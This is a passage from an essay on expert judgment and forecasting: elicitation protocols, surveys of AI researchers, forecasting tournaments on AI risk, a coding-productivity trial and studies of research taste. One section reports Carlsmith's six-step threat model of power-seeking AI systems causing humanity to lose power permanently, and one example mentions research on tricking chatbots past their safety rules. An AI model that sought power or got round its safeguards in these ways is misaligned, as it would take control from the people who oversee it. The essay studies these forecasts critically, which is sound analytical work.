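3. Estimate: each expert privately gives a second set of answers.
4. Aggregate: the coordinator combines the second answers, usually by taking a simple average.

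It helps to check that the experts are answering the same question before averaging their estimates. If one engineer's estimate of a project's cost includes salaries and another's doesn't, the average doesn't estimate the cost either with or without salaries.

In 2018 Victoria Hemming and her colleagues tested the protocol on 14 questions about future conditions on the Great Barrier Reef. They randomly divided 76 participants into eight groups. The groups' averages were almost always more accurate than individual members' estimates, and the second round improved both. But the study had no comparison group that revised its answers alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the discussion and how much from having more time to look things up.

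### Cooke's method

The procedures described so far usually give each expert the same weight. Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed weighting experts by their performance in a test. Along with the questions the organisers want answered, the experts answer perhaps ten or twenty test questions from the same field, to which the organisers know the answers but the experts don't. For each quantity, an expert gives three values that she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance, respectively, of falling below.

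These three values create four bins. With 20 test questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect about one true answer below her lowest value, nine in each of the middle bins and one above her highest value. Cooke measures the gap between the expected shares (p) and the actual shares (s) with

2N × Σ s ln(s / p)

where N is the number of questions and the sum runs over the four bins. The calibration score is the chance that a well-calibrated expert would have a gap at least this large through bad luck.

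Suppose 2, 8, 8 and 2 of the true answers fall into one expert's four bins. Her gap is 1.8 and her calibration score is 0.62. A colleague gives ranges that are much too narrow, so the counts for his bins are 5, 5, 5 and 5. His gap is 20.4 and his calibration score is about 0.0001. A second score, called information, is higher for narrower ranges, since an expert could otherwise do well by giving very wide ones. An expert's weight is the product of the two scores, and anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off gets no weight. Information scores differ much less than calibration scores, so the colleague's narrow ranges would not make up for his low calibration score.

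In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional studies that had used the method. The weighted combination beat equal weights in 32 of them, but this test favored it, because the weights were calculated from the same questions used for scoring. When they calculated the weights from 80% of the test questions and scored the combinations on the rest, the weighted combination still did better in 26 of the 33 studies.

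This is good evidence that differences between experts are partly real, but how much weighting helps depends on what the user wants. On the held-out questions, the performance-weighted combinations were about twice as informative as the equally weighted ones but less well calibrated. They scored higher overall because Colson and Cooke's measure multiplies informativeness by calibration. A dam engineer who mainly fears being surprised might reasonably prefer the wider ranges that equal weights produce. With only a handful of test questions, the weights can also reflect luck, as fitted weights do in Dawes's formulas. The test must also resemble the real task, because an expert who knows last year's flood levels well may have no special skill at predicting floods 50 years from now.

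### The army interview

One person's judgments can also be less independent than they look. In what psychologists call the halo effect, an interviewer who is impressed by a candidate's confidence may also rate him highly for punctuality and teamwork. Six such ratings contain little more information than one, just as ten officers who share an error are little better than one.

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes how the Israeli army asked him in the 1950s to improve the interview it used to decide which recruits suited combat units. Interviewers had talked with each recruit for 15 to 20 minutes and formed a general impression, which turned out to be almost useless for predicting how good a soldier he would be.

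Kahneman had read Meehl's book on formulas. He chose six traits, including responsibility and sociability, and wrote factual questions about each, such as how many jobs the recruit had held and how punctual he had been at work or school. The interviewers had to finish the questions on one trait and score it from 1 to 5 before starting the next, and leave the overall prediction to a formula. They were furious, and one complained that Kahneman was turning them into robots. As a compromise, Kahneman told them to rate the six traits as instructed, then close their eyes, imagine the recruit as a soldier and give him an overall score.

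Several months later, Kahneman compared the scores with commanding officers' evaluations of several hundred recruits. The sum of the six ratings predicted performance much better than the old interviews had, though far from perfectly. To his surprise, the closed-eyes score predicted it just as well. He gave that score the same weight as the sum of the six ratings, and the army kept the interview for decades with few changes.

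Kahneman concluded that intuition adds something if it comes after a disciplined collection of facts, but his account doesn't quite establish this. The closed-eyes score may just have summarised the six ratings the interviewer had just written down, in which case adding it would have improved little. The gain over the old interviews is more convincing, because later research on hiring supports it. In a 2022 reanalysis by Paul Sackett and his colleagues, the average correlation with job performance was 0.42 for structured interviews and 0.19 for unstructured ones.

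### The mediating assessments protocol

In 2019 Kahneman, Dan Lovallo and Olivier Sibony adapted the interview to large decisions by companies. Suppose a board is considering whether to buy a smaller firm. Before anyone studies the firm closely, the directors list the few factors, called mediating assessments, that should decide the matter, such as its finances, its technology and the risk that its best staff will leave. A different analyst examines each factor, if possible without knowing what the others have found, and rates the firm against comparable ones, for example "in the top quarter of firms of this type".

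The directors then discuss the factors one at a time. In *Noise* (2021), Kahneman, Sibony and Cass Sunstein suggest that each director privately rate a factor, discuss it and rate it again, much as in IDEA. The board discusses whether to buy only after it has rated every factor. The directors may then use their intuition, with all the ratings in front of them, and they don't have to follow the total.

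The protocol is a form of structured judgment, in which people still decide but follow a fixed procedure. It keeps an exciting product from influencing the directors' view of the firm's accounts, and it shows them where they disagree. A formula that added up the ratings would remove more noise, but it couldn't account for a fatal flaw on a single factor unless someone had planned for that.

The evidence for the protocol is mostly indirect, coming from the army, hiring interviews and research on independent estimates. A company makes too few acquisitions to learn from its own results, but a bank that makes hundreds of loans could test the protocol by randomly assigning applications to it or to the bank's usual meeting.

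### Language models that read one another's forecasts

AI systems can now do a similar exercise in minutes. *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (Schneider and Schramm, December 2025) reports an experiment in which three language models independently answered 202 yes-or-no questions from a tournament on the forecasting site Metaculus. For each question, the models then read one another's forecasts and reasoning and answered again. The group's forecast was the median of the three.

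Some groups contained three different models (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini Pro 2.5), and others contained three copies of one of them. In half the conditions, every model in a group received the same background information, and in the other half each received a different part of it. The table gives the average log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time scores 0.693.

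| Group | Information | Before | After | p-value of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Same for all | 0.501 | 0.481 | 0.017 |
| Three different models | Split between them | 0.475 | 0.453 | 0.18 |
| Three copies of one model | Same for all | 0.525 | 0.545 | 0.14 |
| Three copies of one model | Split between them | 0.517 | 0.525 | 0.72 |

Accuracy improved significantly only for different models with the same information, by about 4%. Different models with split information improved by a similar amount, but their results varied more, so this could have been chance. Copies of the same model became slightly less accurate, though not significantly so. Schneider and Schramm did not adjust for running four tests. The usual adjustment would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125, and the one significant result, with a p-value of 0.017, would narrowly miss it.

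The researchers had expected the models to gain most when each had different facts to share. But the background information did not make even the independent forecasts significantly more accurate, so the models may have had little worth sharing.

Schneider and Schramm suggest that copies of a model make the same mistakes, so reading one another's reasoning gives them no new perspective. The first-round scores fit this explanation. With the same information, three different models scored 0.024 better than three copies before any exchange, slightly more than the different models gained from the exchange itself.

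## How reliable are expert estimates about AI?

An AI researcher may feel equally sure of her predictions of what the best model will score on a maths test next year and when machines will be able to do every human job. She uses the same knowledge for both. But she has watched models improve on many earlier tests, and within a year she will know whether her first prediction was right. Nobody has seen machines take over every job, so she can't have learned from experience which signs come before it.

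Trustworthy intuition needs valid cues and practice with quick, clear feedback. Questions about AI differ greatly on both counts.

| Question | When the answer arrives | What an expert could have learned from |
|---|---|---|
| What will the best model score on a given test in a year? | Within a year | Many earlier tests and models |
| What will an AI company earn next year? | Within about a year | A few years of growth at a few companies |
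| How much does an AI tool speed up my work? | Only if someone runs a controlled comparison | Many tasks, but never the same task done both ways |
| When will machines be able to do every job? | Perhaps decades from now | Nothing comparable |
| Will AI cause human extinction by 2100? | By 2100, if anyone is left to record it | Nothing comparable |

The third question is harder than it looks. A programmer who uses an AI tool every day gets plenty of practice but never finds out how long the same task would have taken without it. She is like the loan officer who never learns whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

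### Quick surveys and the wording of questions

The best-known quick surveys of AI researchers come from the research group AI Impacts. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first, which 352 researchers answered in 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) describes two more, with 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in October 2023. AI Impacts wrote to people who had recently published at leading AI venues and offered to pay them to take part. About 15% of those it contacted in 2023 did so.

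For each event, participants gave three pairs of years and probabilities, such as a 10% chance within five years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 60. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and averaged the curves. It kept the survey short by giving each person only some of the questions. Only 7.6% of participants said they had thought extensively about when AI would become smarter than humans, so most answers were probably closer to first impressions than analysis.

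Some participants estimated when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated when this would be true of every occupation. The table shows the year by which the combined forecast reached 50%.

| Survey | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

An occupation is made up of tasks, so once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every occupation. Experts' predicted dates for occupations should therefore be no later than their dates for tasks, but they were at least 69 years later in all three surveys.

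Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers about tasks and occupations differed, but the surrounding questions were slightly different. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then named a job that they thought would be among the last to go. They may still have been thinking of that job when they gave a date for all occupations. If such small differences can move an answer by decades, neither date is very reliable.

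The form of the question also affected the answers. In the 2023 survey, people gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years when asked how many years it would take to reach a given probability, but within 34 years when asked for the probability after a given number of years.

A similar problem may affect the answers about extinction. In 2023, 47% of participants thought there was more than a 10% chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Among people asked about the same outcome happening because humans could not control AI, 51% put the chance above 10%. The second event is a special case of the first, so the second figure should have been no higher, though the difference is small enough to be chance.

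Asking more people would not remove the effect of the wording, because everyone in a group reads the same words. It would reduce random noise, though. If individual dates scatter with a standard deviation of 50 years, averaging across the 774 people who answered about occupations reduces the noise to about two years. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends giving a range instead of a single year. With tasks and occupations combined, the experts' forecast gives a 20% chance that full automation will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

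In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) reports that more than 1,000 researchers took part in the newest AI Impacts survey, in December 2024. Their median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open maths problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, and that by October it had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

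Participants misjudged which tasks would be hard as well as how fast AI would improve, so general caution about AI does not fully explain that forecasting error. In 2023, they thought 33 of 39 tasks would probably be feasible within ten years, but expected AI to write a bestselling novel 20 years before it solved a long-standing maths problem.

The forecasts in the 2016 survey had similar errors in both directions. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared the survey's 32 milestones with events six years later and judged the researchers "just right" at the most general level. But AI learned to write high school essays several years earlier than they expected, and it still had not mastered folding laundry or the game Angry Birds, which they had expected it to do by then.

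### Four months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave its participants much more time. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Philip Tetlock helped to found, ran it from June to October 2022. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes four stages. Participants forecast alone, then argued in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then joined mixed teams, and finally considered another team's arguments. The organisers rewarded them for accurate forecasts and for explanations that improved other people's forecasts.

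Few people changed their minds about AI. At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. Because the group of AI experts was small, the 95% confidence interval for their median is wide, from 0.5% to 10%.

The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an existential catastrophe caused by AI, and asked them to look for questions that would be settled by 2030 and might change their minds. The institute reported that the concerned group, all experts, put the chance of such a catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%, about 170 times lower.

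Participants could not prove their estimates right the way people can prove the answer to the bat-and-ball puzzle. They could correct one another's facts, but they had no agreed way to choose between starting points when a superforecaster began with how rarely species die out and an expert began with what a very capable AI might do. Averaging the two groups' numbers would hide this disagreement, and the result would depend mostly on how many people the organisers had invited from each side.

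Estimates of very small risks also depend on how the question is asked. In a separate experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, college graduates' estimates of existential risks from AI were nearly a million times lower when they first saw examples of other unlikely events and their odds.

### What happened to the tournament's short-term forecasts

By 2025, outcomes were known for 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to four AI results that came true.

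| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition maths) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

The experts did better, but both groups did badly. On the 0-to-1 version of the Brier score, where lower is better, forecasts of 8.6% and 2.3% for the Olympiad result score 0.84 and 0.95, while an uninformed guess of 50% would score 0.25. The four results also came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four independent ones.

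On questions about green technology, the experts were less accurate than the superforecasters because they expected faster progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024. The superforecasters' median forecast had been $4.50, and the experts' had been $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year. The superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million tonnes, and the experts 0.60 million.

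Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts on the relevant subject were almost equally accurate, and both groups were far more accurate than educated members of the public. But the typical forecaster was no more accurate than simply assuming that nothing would change, or that the current trend would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but still no more accurate than extending the trend.

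People's accuracy on the 38 short-term questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk, so the organisers could not use it as they had hoped, to judge whose view of the long-term risks to trust. People who forecast next year well may not forecast 2100 well anyway.

### A panel that keeps answering

The institute now runs a three-year panel that provides more regular feedback. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) introduced the panel, which surveys computer scientists, economists and other experts every month, along with superforecasters and the public. The first report covered 339 experts. They disagreed widely about the pace of progress, and their typical forecasts were for much slower progress than the leaders of AI companies predicted.

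Even this careful project had trouble with wording. One question described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, and asked what share of the panel would choose each description when the time came. The average expert expected 23% of the panel to choose "rapid". The institute at first reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress, then corrected the wording in its report and in the post *Introducing LEAP* after readers objected. The two figures can differ widely, because an expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid", would also answer 23%.

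The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes the panel's eighth wave, in which members for the first time gave new answers to a question from the summer of 2025. Repeating a question in the same words shows how much people change their minds as evidence comes in, and avoids the problem of comparing differently worded surveys. The ninth wave, described in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, covered the chance of a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity and when a major government would restrict the release of an AI model. The panel may soon learn whether it was right about the restriction, but that will reveal little about how well it judged the chance of a catastrophe.

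### Delphi and IDEA for AI risk models

Some researchers have used formal elicitation for narrower questions about AI risk. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Steve Barrett, Malcolm Murray and colleagues built nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks, dividing each attack into steps. In a Delphi study, experts estimated how an AI system with a given score on a hacking test would change the number of attackers, their chance of success and the damage. The researchers then combined the estimates in a computer simulation. An earlier pilot by Murray and colleagues used the similar IDEA protocol.

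Security experts have seen many real attacks, so they have a better basis for estimating whether AI would help someone write a convincing fraudulent email than for estimating the risk to humanity by 2100. If their estimates are combined in a model, an organisation can see which one to revise when new evidence arrives. But if all the experts overestimate how much more dangerous a criminal becomes by using an AI with a high test score, the model will include their error. Researchers would have to compare the model's predictions with later attacks to find this mistake.

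### The record up to late 2026

Todd compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. By his count, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Someone who assumed that what the leaders predicted within six months would take six to 18 months would have done well.

Todd had joined the institute's panel in August 2025 and was more optimistic than most of its members. The table includes two of his own forecasts, which he calls rushed.

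| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard maths | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
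| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Some forecasts were accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by this point. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a survey that asked people to forecast only a year ahead. The survey's median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. The median was 20 percentage points too low for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, but close on most of the other tests.

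Todd blames two mistakes for his early errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether this would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread percentages. If a model's odds of solving a problem double every few months, its score may take as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 18%. If a forecaster sees a gain of two points and expects another two, their forecasts will soon be far too low. Todd says he corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and forecast better afterwards, so he does seem to have learned from feedback on short-term questions.

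The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025, has also revised its forecasts repeatedly. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its leader Daniel Kokotajlo, who wrote the summary of Tetlock's forecasting tournament, moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An AI counts as an automated coder if a leading company would rather lay off its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In August, the group moved its dates slightly earlier again.

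The group made a much larger change in its November 2026 *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. Every author now expects that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest date had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026) reported that another forecasting group, Sentinel, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028.

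The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates earlier three times in one year. Good first forecasts need little correction, so this suggests that the original dates were too late, although three random revisions would all go in the same direction one time in four. Nobody can yet check the new dates, but they are early enough that the forecasters will soon get clear feedback.

### Intuition, knowledge or optimism?

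People close to AI development did better than outsiders with excellent forecasting records, but the scores alone don't show why. Insiders may have learned to recognise when a research approach is about to work. They may know more, for example about models their companies haven't released. Or they may expect fast progress in any technology they work on, and AI happened to progress fast.

Optimism alone could earn a forecaster a good score in a year when most milestones arrive. Suppose an optimist gives each of ten milestones an 80% chance of arriving this year, and a sceptic gives each 20%. If eight arrive, the optimist's Brier score is 0.16 and the sceptic's is 0.52 (lower is better). If only two arrive, the scores are reversed. Neither forecaster can tell an easy milestone from a hard one, so which of them scores better depends entirely on how many milestones arrive.

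The tournament's results fit this explanation fairly well, since the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and green technology, but were closer to the truth only in AI. However, the two fields had largely different experts, and the comparison covers only a few questions. Company leaders have a further reason to sound optimistic, because they want to attract customers and investors. They can also help their predictions come true by spending more on research.

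Knowledge probably also explains part of the difference. Superforecasters often start from the usual rate of change, which works well for coups and treaties, but a person who follows AI closely would know sooner that the rate had changed. Todd's improvement during 2025 came from two corrections he could put into words, so it doesn't seem to have depended on intuition.

There is little evidence that insiders have a special intuition. To test for one, researchers would need to give insiders and superforecasters the same information, ask both for quick forecasts, and check whether the insiders were better at predicting which milestones would come first. The test would also need to include a period when progress was slower than expected. Until such a test is done, an organisation that wants a forecast for next year should start from the recent trend and ask several well-informed people whether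 they know a reason for it to change.

### Forecasts against a measured effect

In one test, insiders were poor at estimating what AI could do in ordinary work. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced programmers in early 2025 (summarised in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*). The programmers completed 246 tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools.

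The programmers predicted that AI tools would reduce their task time by 24%. Machine learning specialists predicted a 38% reduction and economists 39%. In fact, tasks took 19% longer with AI. After finishing, the programmers still believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time.

The programmers misjudged their speed even though they had just done the work themselves. Each of them had done each task only one way, either with AI or without it. They may have noticed when AI quickly wrote a page of code and paid less attention to the time they spent waiting for it and correcting it. The trial was small and its participants knew their projects unusually well, so the slowdown might not apply to other programmers, but those limits don't explain the participants' mistaken estimates.

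METR began measuring the effect again in August 2025, with more programmers and newer tools. METR (2026) then reported that the new data were unreliable because more programmers were refusing to take part if they might have to work without AI. Suppose half of all programmers save 40% of their time with AI and the other half save 5%. The true average saving is 22.5%, but if everyone in the first half refuses to join the trial, it will measure only 5%.

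METR thinks programmers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase (quoted in Birchtree, *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). The optimists of 2025 may therefore have expected the gains too early, which would match Todd's finding about company leaders.

The trial matters for forecasts of AI progress because the AI Futures Project's November revision relied mainly on an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one company. If such an estimate comes from what researchers say about their own productivity, it could be far off, and even wrong about whether AI helps at all. Counting lines of code could also mislead, since AI can write longer code that does the same thing. A more reliable method would be to randomly assign which tasks researchers do with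 AI, as long as they were willing to do some without it.

### Splitting an argument into steps

Some experts try to estimate the risk from AI by analysis instead of giving a single impression. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith divided the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

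| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build powerful AI systems that plan and act on their goals | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build systems that don't seek power in unintended ways than systems that do but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some of these systems seek power in ways that cause great harm | 65% |
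| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six numbers gives about 5%. Carlsmith later raised his estimate to more than 10%. Among reviewers of his report who gave their own numbers, estimates ranged from far below 1% to more than 60%, even though they agreed on the steps.

One reason is that multiplication magnifies consistent differences. Six steps at 0.7 each give 0.12, six at 0.8 give 0.26, and six at 0.9 give 0.53. Few people can tell whether their confidence in a premise about future technology should be 0.8 or 0.9, but using 0.9 instead of 0.8 for all six steps doubles the final answer. Random errors do less harm because they partly cancel. If each estimate is off by about 10% of its value in a random direction, the product will typically be off by about 25%, compared with 47% if all six are 10% too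 low.

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls a common misuse of this method the multiple-stage fallacy. He argues that people can make almost anything look unlikely by dividing it into enough stages, because they hesitate to give any stage a probability close to 100%. He says they also forget to judge each later stage as if the earlier ones had already happened, and overlook other routes to the same outcome. His example is the statistician Nate Silver, who in 2015 listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to pass to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave Trump about a 50% chance at each stage, and so about a 2% chance overall. Trump won, although a single win can't prove that the estimate was unreasonable.

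Treating related steps as if they were unrelated can cause a large error. Suppose there is an even chance that AI systems are hard to control in general. If they are, each of six steps has a 95% chance of happening, and if they are not, each has a 45% chance. Each step then has a 70% chance on average, so someone who treats the steps as unrelated will multiply six 70% chances and get 12%. The correct answer is half of 0.95⁶ plus half of 0.45⁶, or about 37%. It is higher because each step that happens is evidence that control is hard, which makes the next step more likely.

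Carlsmith tried to address this problem by stating his probabilities conditionally, but it is hard to predict what one would believe after three or four surprising events. His method still has an advantage over giving a single number, because critics can say which premise they reject. But nobody knows his premises from experience, whereas the groups that estimated the height of the Eiffel Tower from its parts knew roughly how tall a storey is.

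A forecaster can check her steps by also breaking the opposite claim into steps. Suppose she thinks humanity will avoid a catastrophe only if four things go right, and gives each an 80% chance given the ones before. The chance that all four go right is then 41%, which implies a 59% risk of catastrophe. If her six-step argument for a catastrophe gave 5%, the two estimates can't both be right, and she should recheck the steps before reporting either number.

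## Can researchers tell which research will succeed?

A researcher who picks a project is forecasting, usually without putting a number on it, that the question will have a useful answer or that a new method will beat the old one. Research taste is her sense of which problems and approaches will lead to good results before she does the work. *Research Taste*, a page on LessWrong, a forum that many alignment researchers use, calls it "the intuition that guides researchers towards productive lines of inquiry."

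Researchers who rely on taste say that a group can think of far more experiments than it can run, so someone has to choose among them before seeing results. They describe taste as learned: after seeing many projects succeed and fail, a researcher feels excited by some ideas and suspicious of others, often before she can explain why. A newcomer can learn faster by guessing what a mentor will say before asking, then finding out why if the guess was wrong. This account of taste is close to Herbert Simon's view of intuition as recognition, so taste should be trustworthy where researchers have valid cues and quick, clear feedback.

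### Experiments and agendas

Suppose a researcher runs two experiments a week, finishes a project every six months and changes her research agenda every five years. In that time she sees the results of about 500 experiments and ten projects, but only one agenda. She never learns how the agendas she rejected would have turned out, and her colleagues may still disagree about whether the one she chose failed or needed more time. She could therefore learn to predict which experiments will work without getting better at choosing agendas, yet feel equally sure about both.

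Feedback can be slow in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how AI models compute their answers by examining their internals. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes how his team moved away from the ambitious goal of reverse-engineering models. The team now works on proxy tasks, smaller problems that stand in for the real goal and that it can test on today's models. This gives faster feedback, but the team still has to judge whether success on a proxy task indicates progress toward the real goal.

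### Picking the better of two ideas

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) asked 25 specialists in natural language processing, the branch of AI that deals with text, to compare pairs of research ideas. The specialists read descriptions of two ideas with the same aim, such as two ways of tricking a chatbot into ignoring its safety rules, and judged which had done better on a set of benchmarks. Five specialists judged each of the 45 pairs, spending about nine minutes on each judgment. About two-thirds of the specialists had published on the topic they were judging.

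The majority vote was right for 48.9% of the pairs, no better than a coin toss. When Wen's team counted only the specialist who had turned out to be most accurate on each topic, the figure rose to 60%. An AI system that the team had trained on 6,000 earlier pairs was right for 64.4%. When the worse idea had more complicated mathematics, the specialists often chose it.

With only 45 pairs, the specialists' score could be off by about 15 points either way by chance, so they may have some skill that the test didn't detect. The pairs were also harder than the full set of 1,585, on which the AI system scored 77%. All the ideas came from published papers, so the test excluded the hopeless ones that a researcher with good taste would never try.

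The AI system's 77% accuracy shows that the descriptions contain valid cues. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) found the same with 11,488 pairs of ideas from public leaderboards. A small model trained on such pairs was right 77.1% of the time, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5 without that training. An unpredictable environment therefore can't fully explain the specialists' poor score. They may have lacked practice, since few researchers ever see thousands of paired ideas with their results.

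Experts in other sciences also find results hard to predict. According to *SciPredict* (2026), specialists correctly predicted about 20% of experimental outcomes in the natural sciences, and leading AI models predicted between 14% and 26%. But the specialists' confidence was well calibrated, so they could tell which of their predictions were more likely to be right.

### Ratings before and after the work

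Funders usually rate each proposal on its own. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well such ratings match ratings of the finished project. They randomly assigned researchers 43 ideas that experts had already rated, some written by people and some by an AI system. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours each carrying out an idea and wrote a short paper on the results. A new group of 58 reviewers then rated the finished projects without knowing which ideas came from the AI system.

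The table gives the average ratings out of ten before and after the work, and the correlation between the two across ideas.

| Rating | 19 human ideas | Correlation | 24 AI ideas | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 → 4.9 | −0.08 | 5.8 → 4.7 | −0.02 |
| Excitement | 4.4 → 4.5 | 0.21 | 5.7 → 3.9 | −0.32 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 → 4.8 | 0.02 | 6.0 → 4.1 | 0.17 |
| Overall | 4.6 → 4.0 | 0.16 | 5.4 → 3.4 | −0.09 |

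Reviewers first rated the AI ideas higher than the human ideas on all four measures. After the projects were finished, the human ideas scored higher on all four, though with so few projects this could be chance. The correlations between the early and later ratings were near zero, so the early ratings barely helped predict which finished projects reviewers would like.

Si and colleagues read the reviewers' comments to find out why. People who rated the proposals often assumed that the method would work and said little about the experimental design. Those who rated the finished projects could see when a method barely improved on a simple alternative, needed too many resources to run, or had never been tested against strong competing methods.

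The correlations are weaker evidence than the fall in the AI ideas' scores. With about 20 ideas in each group, the study could easily have missed a real correlation of 0.4. The later ratings were also noisy, so even accurate early ratings couldn't have correlated strongly with them. All the ideas were also for new ways of prompting language models, and people had kept them small enough to finish in three months.

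### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste should be at its best when results come back within hours. Jaffe and Sherburn (*TasteVal*, 2026) gave 24 experts and 20 AI models eight AI research problems, such as choosing data for training a model. They only proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coder ran all the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one graphics chip.

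Jaffe and Sherburn estimated that the best expert on each problem needed 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the models, to reach a comparable score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). They chose tasks with quick feedback and told everyone which problem to solve, so they didn't test who would choose better problems.

*Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five AI models could predict, without any feedback, how 288 proposed changes to machine learning programs would affect the programs' scores. Opus 5.5 was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.7 with the actual changes in score, so they accounted for about half of the variation.

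If the effects of many ideas follow a bell curve, the idea a forecaster ranks first will, on average, beat the average idea by √R² times as much as the best idea does, where √R² is the correlation between the forecaster's ratings and the results. Opus 5.5 would get 70% of the possible gain. A researcher with a correlation of 0.2 would get 20%, which is still worth having if rating ideas takes little time or money.

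Bansal and colleagues also report that every model underestimated large effects. Opus 5.5, for example, typically predicted 60% of the change that occurred. But a forecaster who can't fully tell good ideas from bad should keep predictions close to the average. With an R² of 0.49, ideal predictions would be about 49% of the actual changes, so the model's predictions were, if anything, slightly too extreme.

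*rTaste* (Kanke, 2026) avoided the usual problem of rejected ideas going untested. Six AI models read recent papers, proposed sets of five small experiments, estimated each experiment's chance of passing a threshold and ranked the five. Another AI system then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last. The forecasts had an average Brier score of 0.192 (lower is better), compared with 0.240 for a forecaster who knew only how often such experiments passed. A model's top-ranked experiment was the most valuable in its set 38% of the time, compared with 20% for a random pick, but choosing the experiment the model wrote down first worked about as well. AI models did all the judging, and the study included no human researchers for comparison.

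### Does more thought help?

None of these experiments compares the same people judging research both quickly and slowly. The AI models are a rough substitute because researchers can control how much a model reasons before it answers.

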